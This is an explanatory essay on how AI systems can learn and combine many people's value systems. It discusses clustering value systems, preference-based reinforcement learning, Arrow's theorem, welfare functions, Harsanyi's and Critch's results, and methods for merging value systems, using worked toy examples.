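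Suppose we form two groups. Ana and Ben get weights of 0.8 for efficiency and 0.2 for sustainability, which rank the city first and the back road last. Chloe and Dev get 0.1 and 0.9, which reverse the order. These weights mispredict one of Ana's answers and one of Ben's, so representativeness is 1 − (1/3 + 1/3)/4 = 0.83. The two groups disagree about every pair, so conciseness is 1.

We could also give Ben a separate group with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which match all of Ben's answers. Representativeness then rises to 0.92. But Ben's group and Ana's disagree about only one pair in three, so conciseness falls to 0.33.

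Whether the third group is worth having depends on how we combine the two measures. The 2025 paper divides conciseness by (1 − representativeness), and a higher score is better. Two groups score 6 and three groups score 4, so two groups are better. A 2026 version of the method divides (1 − representativeness) by (1 + conciseness), and a lower score is better. Two groups then score 0.083 and three groups 0.063, so three groups are better. The second formula is meant to give priority to representativeness, and it does so so strongly that any description that fits everyone perfectly scores 0, the best possible result, even if every person has their own group and some of the groups are identical.

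### Swiss train travellers

The 2025 algorithm starts with each person's comparisons of options, both overall and on each value. A neural network scores the options on each value, and each group of people has its own set of weights for those values, with a fixed maximum number of groups. The algorithm then alternates between two steps. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall choices, then adjusts the network and the weights to predict those choices better and make the groups more distinct. If the scores for a value start to contradict people's comparisons on that value, a penalty grows until they agree again. Because this process can get stuck on a poor grouping, the algorithm keeps several candidate solutions, randomly changes some of them, and discards the worst.

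Learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards can fail, because many sets of scores fit the same comparisons on a value, and some of them make a person's overall preferences impossible to represent. Suppose option X scores 1 on the first value and 0 on the second, Y scores 0 and 1, and Z comes between them on both values. Someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z. If Z scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce this order. If Z scores 0.3 and 0.7, no weights do, because Z's weighted total always lies between those of X and Y.

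Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied the algorithm to real choices by 388 travellers in Switzerland. Each had chosen nine times between two train trips that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. With one set of weights for everybody, the model matched 81% of the choices. When the researchers learned the grounding first and the weights afterwards, it matched 75%.

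With three groups, the model matched 85%. The groups cared mainly about comfort (about 262 travellers), time (88) and cost (38). In the time group, 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. In the cost group, 16% were going shopping, compared with 8% overall. The algorithm had no information about the trips' purpose, so these differences are some evidence that the groups are real.

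There are also reasons for doubt. The algorithm always used as many groups as the researchers allowed. Its own score was highest with two, but the researchers chose three because the third group noticeably improved representativeness. Coherence was a perfect 1, but no traveller had said which trip was more comfortable. The researchers had filled in these comparisons by rule, counting a trip as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. The perfect score therefore shows that the network learned the researchers' definitions, but not whether the travellers shared them. In the 28% of cases where the two criteria did not both favour the same trip, the network could rate either trip as more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this is why the single set of weights relied almost entirely on comfort.

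They also trained an ordinary reward model, with one score for everybody and no explicit values. It matched 96% of the choices. Its internal scores agreed with the comparisons on each value only about half the time or less, which is no better than guessing, so they could not be used to explain a choice in terms of comfort or cost. But it predicted the choices much better than the three-group model did. Unless it memorised them, some of the apparent disagreement between the groups may come from modelling everyone's choices as a weighted sum of three simple values.

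### From groups to policies

A train traveller makes one choice between two trips, but many AI systems have to make a long series of decisions. For these cases, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method so that it also learns a policy for each group. They first run a version of the 2025 algorithm on a fixed set of comparisons to get a rough grounding and rough groups. The system then repeats four steps:

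1. It acts in the environment, using the current policy for one group's weights, and records what happens.
2. Every few hundred actions, it shows pairs of recorded trajectories to randomly chosen people. They say which trajectory is better on each value and which they prefer overall.
3. It updates the shared reward vector and the weights, and reassigns people to groups.
4. It trains the policy on the new rewards. One network covers all the groups, and produces a particular group's policy when given that group's weights.

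The researchers tested the new method on two small simulated societies. One had 15 firefighters with five different value systems, in a simplified version of the burning building. The other had 28 agents with 14 different value systems, who judged a car by whether it reached its destination, respected pedestrians and avoided bumpy roads. They compared the method with the 2025 method followed by ordinary policy training, and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm that learns a reward vector and policies but does not look for groups. After running PbMORL, they matched each person to the best-fitting weights from an evenly spaced set.

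The table's last column shows the largest loss, under any weights, from using the groups' policies instead of policies trained on the true rewards. The figures are averages over ten runs, and the coherence column also averages over the values.

| Society and method | Groups | Representativeness | Coherence | Conciseness | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefighters, 2025 method | 2 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 46.7 |
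| Firefighters, PbMORL | 2–4 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| Firefighters, new method | 4–5 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Car, 2025 method | 1–5 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 18.6 |
| Car, PbMORL | 5–9 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 1.8 |
| Car, new method | 4–6 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 1.5 |

I think the first row matters most because it shows that a model can predict people's comparisons well and still be a bad guide to action.

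The 2025 method matched 92% of the firefighters' overall preferences, about as many as PbMORL, but the policies trained on its rewards were useless. During training, a policy can discover behaviour unlike anything in the original comparisons, and the learned rewards may score that behaviour wrongly. The new method reduces this problem by asking people about the system's current behaviour.

The new method has a clear advantage over PbMORL in the firefighter simulation, but in the car simulation the difference in loss is well within the variation between runs. Its questions are easier to answer, since people only report their own preferences, whereas PbMORL needs answers for arbitrary weights that perhaps nobody holds. Its policies were usually close to the best possible ones, but in the firefighter simulation only 47% of the groups' policies were among them. Sometimes two groups with different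 value systems ended up with the same policy.

The number of questions is a bigger obstacle. With the settings that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list, 11 of the 15 simulated firefighters judge 300 pairs in each of 400 rounds. Each firefighter judges an average of 88,000 pairs, each on two values and overall. Real people can't answer that many questions, and the researchers say that real applications will need far fewer.

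### Different meanings and mistakes

All the simulated people in these tests shared exactly the same grounding, yet the new method's grounding for comfort in the car simulation got a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a shared grounding may not exist in multicultural societies. Without one, a model could match every answer a person gave and still be wrong about that person's reasons. In the toy society, Ben prefers the highway to the back road partly because of the nature reserve, but a model with a grounding based on fuel can explain Ben's choices only through the weights.

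Mistakes cause a similar problem. If a driver keeps taking the city route, they may not care about fuel, or they may care a lot and not know that the highway uses less. Both explanations fit the trips, and watching more trips like these won't show which is right. Liscio and colleagues note that critics of inverse reinforcement learning consider it infeasible to estimate a person's rationality and values at the same time. An algorithm therefore has to assume something about how people make mistakes. In the single-agent firefighter test, the simulated firefighters chose worse actions less often, following the same formula that the algorithm used to interpret their choices. This probably helped the algorithm recover the weights so precisely, but real people's mistakes are unlikely to follow the formula so closely.

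Liscio and colleagues suggest that an AI agent should discuss its estimates of a person's values with that person. In their example, a citizen called Amber takes part in an online debate about COVID-19 rules, and her agent finds that its estimate of her values differs from the value system estimated for society as a whole. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, the agent may have misread her behaviour, or the society's value system may need to be reviewed. The agent could ask why she voted for a particular proposal and correct its estimate if necessary. So far this is only a proposal, and people can also give mistaken or strategic reasons. But a driver who says "I didn't know the highway used less fuel" tells the assistant something it could not have learned from the trips.

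## What the theorems on combining preferences rule out

Even with accurate information about each person's preferences, an AI system needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for combining those preferences into a collective one. Voting, the obvious candidate, can fail with only three people and three options.

### A vote that goes round in circles

Eva, Femi and Gus share a self-driving car, which can take the city route, the highway or the back road from the earlier examples. Eva cares only about speed. Femi wants to save fuel without losing too much time. Gus loves the view from the back road and otherwise wants to arrive quickly.

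| Passenger | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eva | city | highway | back road |
| Femi | highway | back road | city |
| Gus | back road | city | highway |

Eva and Gus prefer the city route to the highway. Eva and Femi prefer the highway to the back road. But Femi and Gus prefer the back road to the city route, so the majority's preferences form a circle. Whichever route the car takes, two of the three passengers would prefer the same alternative.

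The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and such a circle is now called a Condorcet cycle. The car could hold a vote between two routes and then another between the winner and the third, but the route left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever programs the order of the votes chooses the route.

If three people each rank three options without ties, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6%) produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, this share grows with the number of people and options. The calculation assumes that all combinations are equally likely, and cycles can be much rarer if they are even slightly unequal in likelihood.

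### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better than majority voting. Each person ranks the options, possibly with ties, and the rule has to work out a collective preference from these rankings. The modern version of the theorem, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), has five conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
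2. Social ordering: the collective preference is always a ranking, possibly with ties. It compares every pair of options and is transitive, so it never goes round in a circle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. If people change their minds about a third option, the order of the first two stays the same.
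5. Non-dictatorship: there is no one whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting meets all of them except social ordering.

The proof uses the same three rankings as the car example. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the collective ranking puts that option higher, even if everyone else disagrees. By weak Pareto, all the people together are decisive. Suppose we split any decisive group with at least two members into two parts. The first part ranks the routes as Eva does, the second as Femi does, and everyone outside the group as Gus does. Both parts prefer the highway to the back road, so the collective ranking puts the highway above the back road.

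If the city route is above the back road in this ranking, the first part has got its way alone, since nobody else wanted that. If it is not above the back road, it must be below the highway, and the second part has got its way alone. By independence, the same part would win on that pair whatever people thought of the remaining route.

A part that can decide the ranking of one pair can decide every pair. Suppose the first part can put the city route above the back road against everyone else's wishes. Suppose also that its members rank the city route first, the back road second and the highway third, while everyone else puts the back road on top. The collective ranking then has the city route above the back road, and the back road above the highway because everyone agrees on that. It must therefore have the city route above the highway, however the others rank those two. Similar steps cover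 every other pair, so the smaller part is decisive. We can keep splitting until the decisive group has one member, who is a dictator.

### Which conditions an AI system needs

Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick only a winner, or only a set of acceptable options, so the car does not avoid the problem by choosing a route without ranking them all. Keeping the ranking but relaxing transitivity for ties also helps little, because Allan Gibbard showed that every remaining rule then gives each member of some fixed group a veto. A more modest rule ranks one option above another only when everyone agrees. An AI system could use this rule to discard options that everybody finds worse than some other option, and then let people talk or toss a coin, but in the car example the rule would discard no routes.

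Whether a system needs an unrestricted domain depends on its task. Suppose all passengers care only about time and fuel, and differ only in how they weight them. The highway is almost as fast as the city route and almost as economical as the back road, so no passenger will rank it last. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning the options can be arranged in a line so that each person likes them less the further they are in either direction from that person's favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, majority voting never cycles, and the median voter's favourite wins.

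So a navigation system that weighed only time and fuel could safely use majority voting. Adding a third value, Gus's love of the view, is enough to bring the cycle back. The designer of a general chatbot can't know in advance what people will disagree about, and so can't assume their preferences will be of a kind that avoids cycles. Discussion might help, since experiments in which groups deliberated before giving their opinions are consistent with the idea that discussion makes preferences more single-peaked.

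Amartya Sen found that weak Pareto, which looks like the hardest condition to give up, conflicts with individual rights. In his example, two men called Lewd and Prude have one copy of a controversial novel. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. If each decides about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, even though both would prefer the reverse. An assistant that always protects people's private choices will therefore sometimes produce a result that everyone likes less than some alternative.

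Few people would want a shared assistant to have a dictator, but the condition that forbids one excludes only the most extreme inequality. Conitzer and colleagues mention that developers might give more weight to experienced evaluators. This would violate anonymity, the stronger requirement that swapping two people's ballots doesn't change the result, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone a dictator.

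This leaves independence, which Conitzer and colleagues regard as the condition to weaken if people only provide rankings. Most familiar voting methods for three or more options already violate it, including the Borda count, which gives options points for their places in each ranking. Independence also excludes useful information. Suppose Femi ranks the highway first of ten routes and the city route last, while Eva ranks the city route just above the highway. The eight routes between them in Femi's ranking suggest that his preference is stronger than Eva's, but a rule that satisfies independence must ignore those routes when comparing the two.

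Without independence, however, the result can depend on how someone lists the options. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, each gets 26% of first choices, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Near-copies like these are common among the answers a chatbot could give, so a developer who collects votes on such answers needs a voting rule that handles them well.

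### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Arrow used only people's rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If we can compare different people's utilities, there are many more ways to combine preferences. The numbers below give the three passengers the same rankings as before, but also show how strongly they feel.

| | City | Highway | Back road |
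| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eva | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Femi | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Gus | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Sum | **16** | 15 | 12 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| Product | 50 | **84** | 54 |

The last three rows are social welfare functions, formulas that score an outcome from everyone's utilities. Each gives every route a single number, so none can produce a cycle, but each chooses a different route. The utilitarian rule adds the utilities and chooses the city route, even though Femi hates it. The egalitarian rule uses only the utility of whoever is worst off and chooses the back road. Nash welfare multiplies the utilities and chooses the highway. It is a compromise between the other two. Doubling anyone's utility doubles the product, so an extra point matters more when it goes to someone who has little.

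Suppose Femi had answered on a scale ten times as long, with 10, 60 and 30 for the three routes. Femi's preferences are the same, but the highway now has the highest sum and the city route has the highest minimum. The highway still has the highest product, because every route's product is ten times larger. If we instead add 10 to each of Femi's original numbers, the city route still has the highest sum, but the highest product moves from the highway to the city route.

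Each rule therefore needs a different kind of comparison. For the sum, one point has to mean the same for everybody. For the minimum, we have to be able to say who is worse off. The product needs a meaningful zero for each person, but no common unit. In bargaining theory, this zero is usually what the person would get without an agreement, so those with a good alternative start from a stronger position.

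Sen showed in 1970 that a form of Arrow's theorem still holds for cardinal utilities if we can't compare them across people. If we can compare levels or units of utility, or if utilities have a common zero, some rules satisfy all the corresponding versions of Arrow's conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem.

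These comparisons are hard to justify. We could give everyone's favourite option 1 and their least favourite 0, but this treats a passenger who barely cares about the route like one who gets sick on winding roads. It is also unclear whether someone who is happy with cheap food should count as no better off than someone who is satisfied only with caviar. Comparing people's money or travel time is easier, but it leaves out much of what they care about. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utilities directly, using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice.

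People could also grade the options with words such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor", and the options could be ranked by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this satisfies versions of all five of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, and nobody has to say how much better "good" is than "acceptable". But everyone has to mean roughly the same thing by the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if people may have very different standards for awarding a grade, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

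Learning algorithms do not remove this problem. An assistant can watch Eva choose between routes for years and learn how she trades time for fuel, but her choices don't show whether her gain is larger than Gus's loss. If the assistant adds their utilities anyway, its designer has chosen an exchange rate between the two, perhaps without noticing.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi tried to show that the sum has a special status among formulas for combining preferences. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves states his theorem for a fixed group of people who face lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability. Harsanyi assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries obey expected utility theory, that the group's preferences do too, and that a strong form of the Pareto condition holds. Under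 this condition, if everyone finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, the group does too, and if someone also strictly prefers A, so does the group.

It follows that the collective utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person. In a coin toss between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for those outcomes. The group's expected utility must also be halfway between its own two values, because the group obeys expected utility theory too. By the Pareto condition, the group's value can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. The formula that combines them must therefore preserve halfway points, and the corresponding points for every other probability. Only a weighted sum does this, apart from an added constant that doesn't change any ranking.

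The theorem supports adding utilities but doesn't determine their weights, which the passengers are likely to argue about. With equal weights, the city route wins in the table above. If Femi's utilities count ten times as much as the others', the highway wins, and if Gus's do, the back road wins with 66 points against 61 for the city route. All three sets of weights satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions. Greaves accepts that the theorem establishes at most this weighted version of utilitarianism. A further condition that treats everyone alike can make the weights equal, but it has no definite meaning until the utilities are on a common scale.

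Some critics reject the conclusion because it ignores equality. Suppose the car has one free seat, and Eva and Femi want it equally. With equal weights, giving the seat to Eva is as good as tossing a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin is fairer. But a group that prefers the coin toss to both of its possible results violates expected utility theory, under which no lottery is better than its best possible result. A defender of Harsanyi could reply that being passed over without a chance is bad for Femi, and that Femi's utility should include this. An assistant would then have to learn how much people care about fair procedures as well as which seats they want.

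The Pareto condition has a similar problem. Suppose the car can assign seats by either of two coin tosses. The first gives seats to both Eva and Femi or to neither, and the second gives a seat to exactly one of them. Each has a 50% chance of a seat either way, so if they care only about their own seats, both are indifferent between the tosses. The Pareto condition then requires the group to be indifferent too. But anyone who thinks equality matters in itself will prefer the first toss, because it always gives Eva and Femi the same outcome.

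Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, about what the utilities measure. Eva's 7 for the highway means that she finds it exactly as good as a lottery with a 4 in 7 chance of the city route and a 3 in 7 chance of the back road. The number may reflect her attitude to risk more than how good the highway is for her. If she is cautious, her number for a safe compromise will be high. Greaves answers that "well-being" had no single precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it one, and the dispute is about words. This is a good defence of Harsanyi, but the designer of an assistant still has to decide which numbers to add. If the utilities are based on lotteries, each person's attitude to risk will influence which route everybody takes.

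### When people also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities, but people who share an AI system may disagree about how the world works as well as about what they want. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two people who build a machine to act for both of them. Each judges the machine's policy by their own beliefs and utilities. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy looks better to one of them without looking worse to the other.

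In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Alice is 90% sure that it will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. They could instead agree on a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

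A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out this bet. If Alice has more than two thirds of the weight, the robot always gives her the whole cake. If she has less than one third, it gives Bob the whole cake, and in between it splits the cake. The colour makes no difference, except when the weights produce an exact tie. Critch shows that even then, at least one of the two does worse than under the bet.

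Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal machine has to change the weights as it learns. At each step it multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability which that person's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its own actions. It then chooses what to do by adding up

starting weight × probability of the observations × expected utility

for the two people, using each person's own beliefs for both the probability and the expected utility. If Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, which is more than two thirds, and gets the cake.

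The arithmetic is the same as for updating a belief on new evidence. The machine acts as if it were unsure whether the world works as Alice thinks, in which case only Alice's utility matters, or as Bob thinks, in which case only Bob's does. If they share all their beliefs, both weights shrink by the same factor, which gives the same result as Harsanyi's fixed weights. If they don't, small differences compound. Suppose Alice gave each of ten observations a probability of 60%, and Bob gave each 40%. If they started with equal weights, Alice would now have 98% and Bob 2%. Bob would lose nearly all influence over the machine for making worse predictions, even if those predictions had nothing to do with what Bob wants.

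Such bets are suspect, since Alice and Bob both like theirs only because they disagree about the colour, and they can't both be right. Whatever happens, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40. If red and green are equally likely, each can expect only 15 from the bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem "spurious unanimity" and gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances of winning. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, whom Greaves cites, argue that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. A robot built on this principle would use the best available estimate of the probabilities and might split the cake, even though both owners asked for the bet.

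The better approach depends on what the machine is for. Critch wants to make it attractive for rivals, such as two countries, to share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. Each rival will use its own beliefs to decide whether to cooperate, so a policy that overrides those beliefs could prevent an agreement. Critch also assumes that both sides know what the other believes and still disagree, so neither is taking advantage of the other's ignorance. That assumption is much less plausible for a chatbot whose users have never met or negotiated.

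Even for two countries, Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal, because any change that helped Bob would make Alice worse off. Critch therefore leaves the starting weights to bargaining, in which each side will compare the offer with what it could get on its own, and may exaggerate how well it would do alone.

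## Merging value systems into one, or into several

The theorems on voting and utilities are about preferences between particular options. Some researchers prefer to merge people's value systems, because a merged value system can also judge options that nobody has ranked yet. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. Only about 6.5% of residents voted in the 2023 round in Paris, and studies have found that low turnout favours wealthier citizens. If the city had an estimate of what all its residents value, it could consider this alongside the votes.

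### The consensus closest to everyone

Lera-Leri and colleagues published the first method for merging value systems. Each person has already scored how far each action promotes each value, from −1 to 1, and the method looks for the consensus scores that are closest to everyone's. If x is the consensus score, xᵢ is person i's score and wᵢ is that person's influence, the method minimises

(Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x|^p)^(1/p),

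where p is a number from 1 to infinity that the decision-maker chooses. A higher p gives more importance to large disagreements.

Suppose five people with equal influence score how far a congestion charge promotes fairness, and their scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.9.

| p | Consensus | Sum of distances | Largest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 (the median) | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.28 (the mean) | 2.72 | 1.18 |
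| infinity | −0.05 (the midpoint between the extremes) | 3.35 | 0.85 |

With p = 1, only the sum of the distances matters. Moving the consensus down from 0.6 would bring it closer to two people but further from three, so it stays at the median. With p = infinity, only the largest distance matters, so the two most extreme scores determine the consensus.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 "utilitarian" because it minimizes total disagreement. They call p = infinity "egalitarian" because it does the most for the person furthest from the consensus, and they compare this to John Rawls's principle of looking at society from the position of the worst-off. Both names come from earlier work on social choice.

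The names "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" are misleading, because a person can be close to the consensus without being well off. Utilitarian and egalitarian rules usually compare people's utilities, as they do in *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) and in the example of the shared car. Suppose the scores also show how much each person would gain or lose from the charge. If three people score it 0.1 and two score it −0.9, the median is 0.1, so the "utilitarian" consensus favours the charge. But the group would lose 1.5 in total, so a utilitarian in the usual sense would reject it.

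The mean, −0.3, gives the right answer here. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), which deals with the allocation of donor hearts, shows when averaging works in general. If people's utilities are weighted sums of the same measured features and differ only in the weights, then averaging the weights gives the average utility. In that case the real utilitarian solution is p = 2, which Lera-Leri and colleagues place between the two ends.

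The "egalitarian" consensus can also harm the worst-off. If the first of the five people raised their score from 0.8 to 1, the midpoint would rise to 0.05 and the consensus would favour the charge, even though the fifth person still expects to lose 0.9.

Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = infinity for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, which matter greatly to a few people with restricted mobility. This would help those people only if their scores were the most extreme, and an equally extreme opponent of spending money on ramps would have just as much influence. Giving people with restricted mobility a larger weight wᵢ would be more direct, but the weights drop out of the formula when p is infinite.

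### A consensus for Europe

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on the European Values Study, a large survey, and treated each of 34 countries as one person. They used two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's weight for religiosity is the share of its people who consider religion important, which was 94% in Georgia and 22% in Czechia. To find out what the values mean in each country, the researchers looked at what its religious and non-religious people thought of divorce and of same-sex couples as parents. They present this as a simplified illustration, not as a finding about Europe.

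The results below come from *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study. The last two columns show the consensus on how religious people judge same-sex parents, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| p | Weight of religiosity, countries equal | Weight of religiosity, by population | Same-sex parents, countries equal | Same-sex parents, by population |
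| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | −0.288 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.224 | −0.128 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.200 | −0.154 |
| infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.148 |

If all countries count equally, religiosity has more than half the weight for every p. If they count by population, large countries such as Germany, France and Britain shift most of the weight to permissiveness for p = 1 and p = 2. With p = infinity, population makes no difference. The result, 0.58, is halfway between Georgia and Czechia, and the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

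The figure of 0.504 is a tie, although it looks like a narrow win for religiosity. In the published country data, 17 countries are above 0.5 and 17 are below, so every number between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 has the same total distance from the countries' values. The program could equally have returned 0.49, which would have favored permissiveness.

The results for p = infinity are also partly arbitrary. The formula minimises only the largest distance across all the judgements, which here concerns what non-religious people think of same-sex parents (−0.85 in Azerbaijan and 0.70 in Iceland). The other numbers can then vary within limits without increasing that distance. For non-religious people's view of divorce, the 2022 paper reports 0.23 and the 2024 paper 0.16, but according to the country data, any value from about −0.01 to 0.32 is equally good. A decision-maker could avoid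 this by merging each judgement separately.

The 2024 paper adds a case with real individuals. In 2020, residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. Other researchers used these answers to estimate which of five values each person considered relevant to each policy, and recorded the estimates in a table for each person, with 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. When Lera-Leri and colleagues merged the tables of 795 people with p = 1, the result was all zeros, because no majority considered any value relevant to any policy. The closest was leadership, which 45% considered relevant to the policy of the municipality taking charge. With p = infinity, every entry was 0.5 and all five values tied for importance.

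Going from p = 1 to p = infinity halved the largest disagreement with the table, from 1 to 0.5, but raised the average disagreement from about 0.09 to 0.5. Neither table is much use to a government. The p = 2 table is more informative because each entry is the share of people who considered the value relevant.

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how far the consensus for each p is from the consensus at either end of the range before choosing p. The plot shows how the choice of p affects the consensus, but not which choice is fair. The halfway point was near p = 3 in the energy data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. It can also differ between the judgements (what values mean) and the weights (how much they matter), so the same p may give a consensus closer to one end for the judgements and closer to the other for the weights.

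### How a merger can overturn a unanimous choice

The method merges people's judgements in one step and their weights in another. Together, these steps can lead to a decision that nobody wants.

Suppose Hugo and Iris share an assistant that has to choose between a train and a car. Hugo cares mostly about comfort and finds the train more comfortable but less safe. Iris cares mostly about safety and finds the train safer but less comfortable. A positive number in the table means the train is ahead.

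| | Weight of comfort | Train's lead in comfort | Weight of safety | Train's lead in safety | Train's overall lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugo | 0.9 | 2 | 0.1 | −2 | 1.6 |
| Iris | 0.1 | −2.4 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.56 |
| Merged | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

The train's overall lead over the car is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6 for Hugo and 0.1 × (−2.4) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.56 for Iris, so both clearly prefer the train. But averaging their weights and judgements gives the train a lead of 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.1, so the assistant books the car. Changing p doesn't reliably help, because with two people the average is among the best solutions for every p.

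The merger goes wrong because each person likes the train for the value they care about most, and the separate averages lose this connection. If the assistant instead worked out each person's overall preference and then averaged the two, the train would win by 1.58.

Sierra and colleagues had already noted that the order in which a system combines values and people can matter. It can combine each person's values first and then the people, or combine the people on each value first and then the values. They point out that plain averages give the same result either way. This is true in their model because the average gives every value the same weight for everybody. It no longer holds once people have their own weights, as Hugo and Iris do.

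This problem doesn't arise if everyone agrees on what the values mean. The overall lead is then proportional to the weights, so the average weights produce the average preference, as in the heart transplant case. This is an advantage of the shared grounding that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume when they learn clusters of value systems.

Economists have studied a very similar problem with beliefs. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, much as a value system multiplies weights by judgements. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that derive their beliefs only from the members' beliefs and their utilities only from the members' utilities. They proved that if such a group keeps any belief that all its members share, and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another, then one member must dictate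 the group's beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler later showed that a group can average beliefs and utilities separately if we adapt the requirement to respect unanimous preferences.

Alice and Bob's bet over the cake gave one reason to weaken that requirement, since they agreed to bet only because their beliefs differed. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) extends this objection to all cases in which people agree on an option for different reasons. Hugo and Iris are an example, since each thinks the other is wrong about the train. Mongin doesn't assume that anyone is irrational, because the problem is how the reasons differ across the group.

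*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) gives an example from law in which three judges must decide whether a defendant has to pay damages. For damages, the law requires that the defendant had a duty to take care, was negligent, and thereby caused the damage. Each judge rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so all three would deny damages. But each point has a majority of two to one, so the defendant has to pay if the court votes point by point.

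In this case the court could avoid the conflict by requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each point, but this doesn't always work. Suppose a decision depends on at least five points, and no single point is necessary or sufficient for a positive decision. Nehring proves that every way of deciding point by point can then overturn a unanimous verdict, unless it makes someone a dictator.

Nehring thinks unanimity should count when people are deciding about their own interests, but that it has much less force when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. This seems right to me for Hugo and Iris. Only they have to travel, so the assistant should book the train. Energy policy is harder to classify, because residents pay for it but are also responsible for its effects on other people.

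Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest judging a merged value system by the decisions it leads to. Under their principle of minimal decision divergence, these decisions should be as similar as possible to those that people's own value systems would lead to. In participatory budgeting, for example, we could work out which projects each citizen's value system would fund, then look for the merged value system whose list of projects is closest to those lists.

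This would prevent the mistake with the train. But we still would not know which merged value system to use, because Hugo's value system and Iris's both lead to the train and so both have zero divergence. They could still lead to different choices for the next trip, so it matters which decisions we test. Abia Alonso and colleagues leave developing an algorithm to future work, and they expect methods of this kind to need more data and computing power than a general one.

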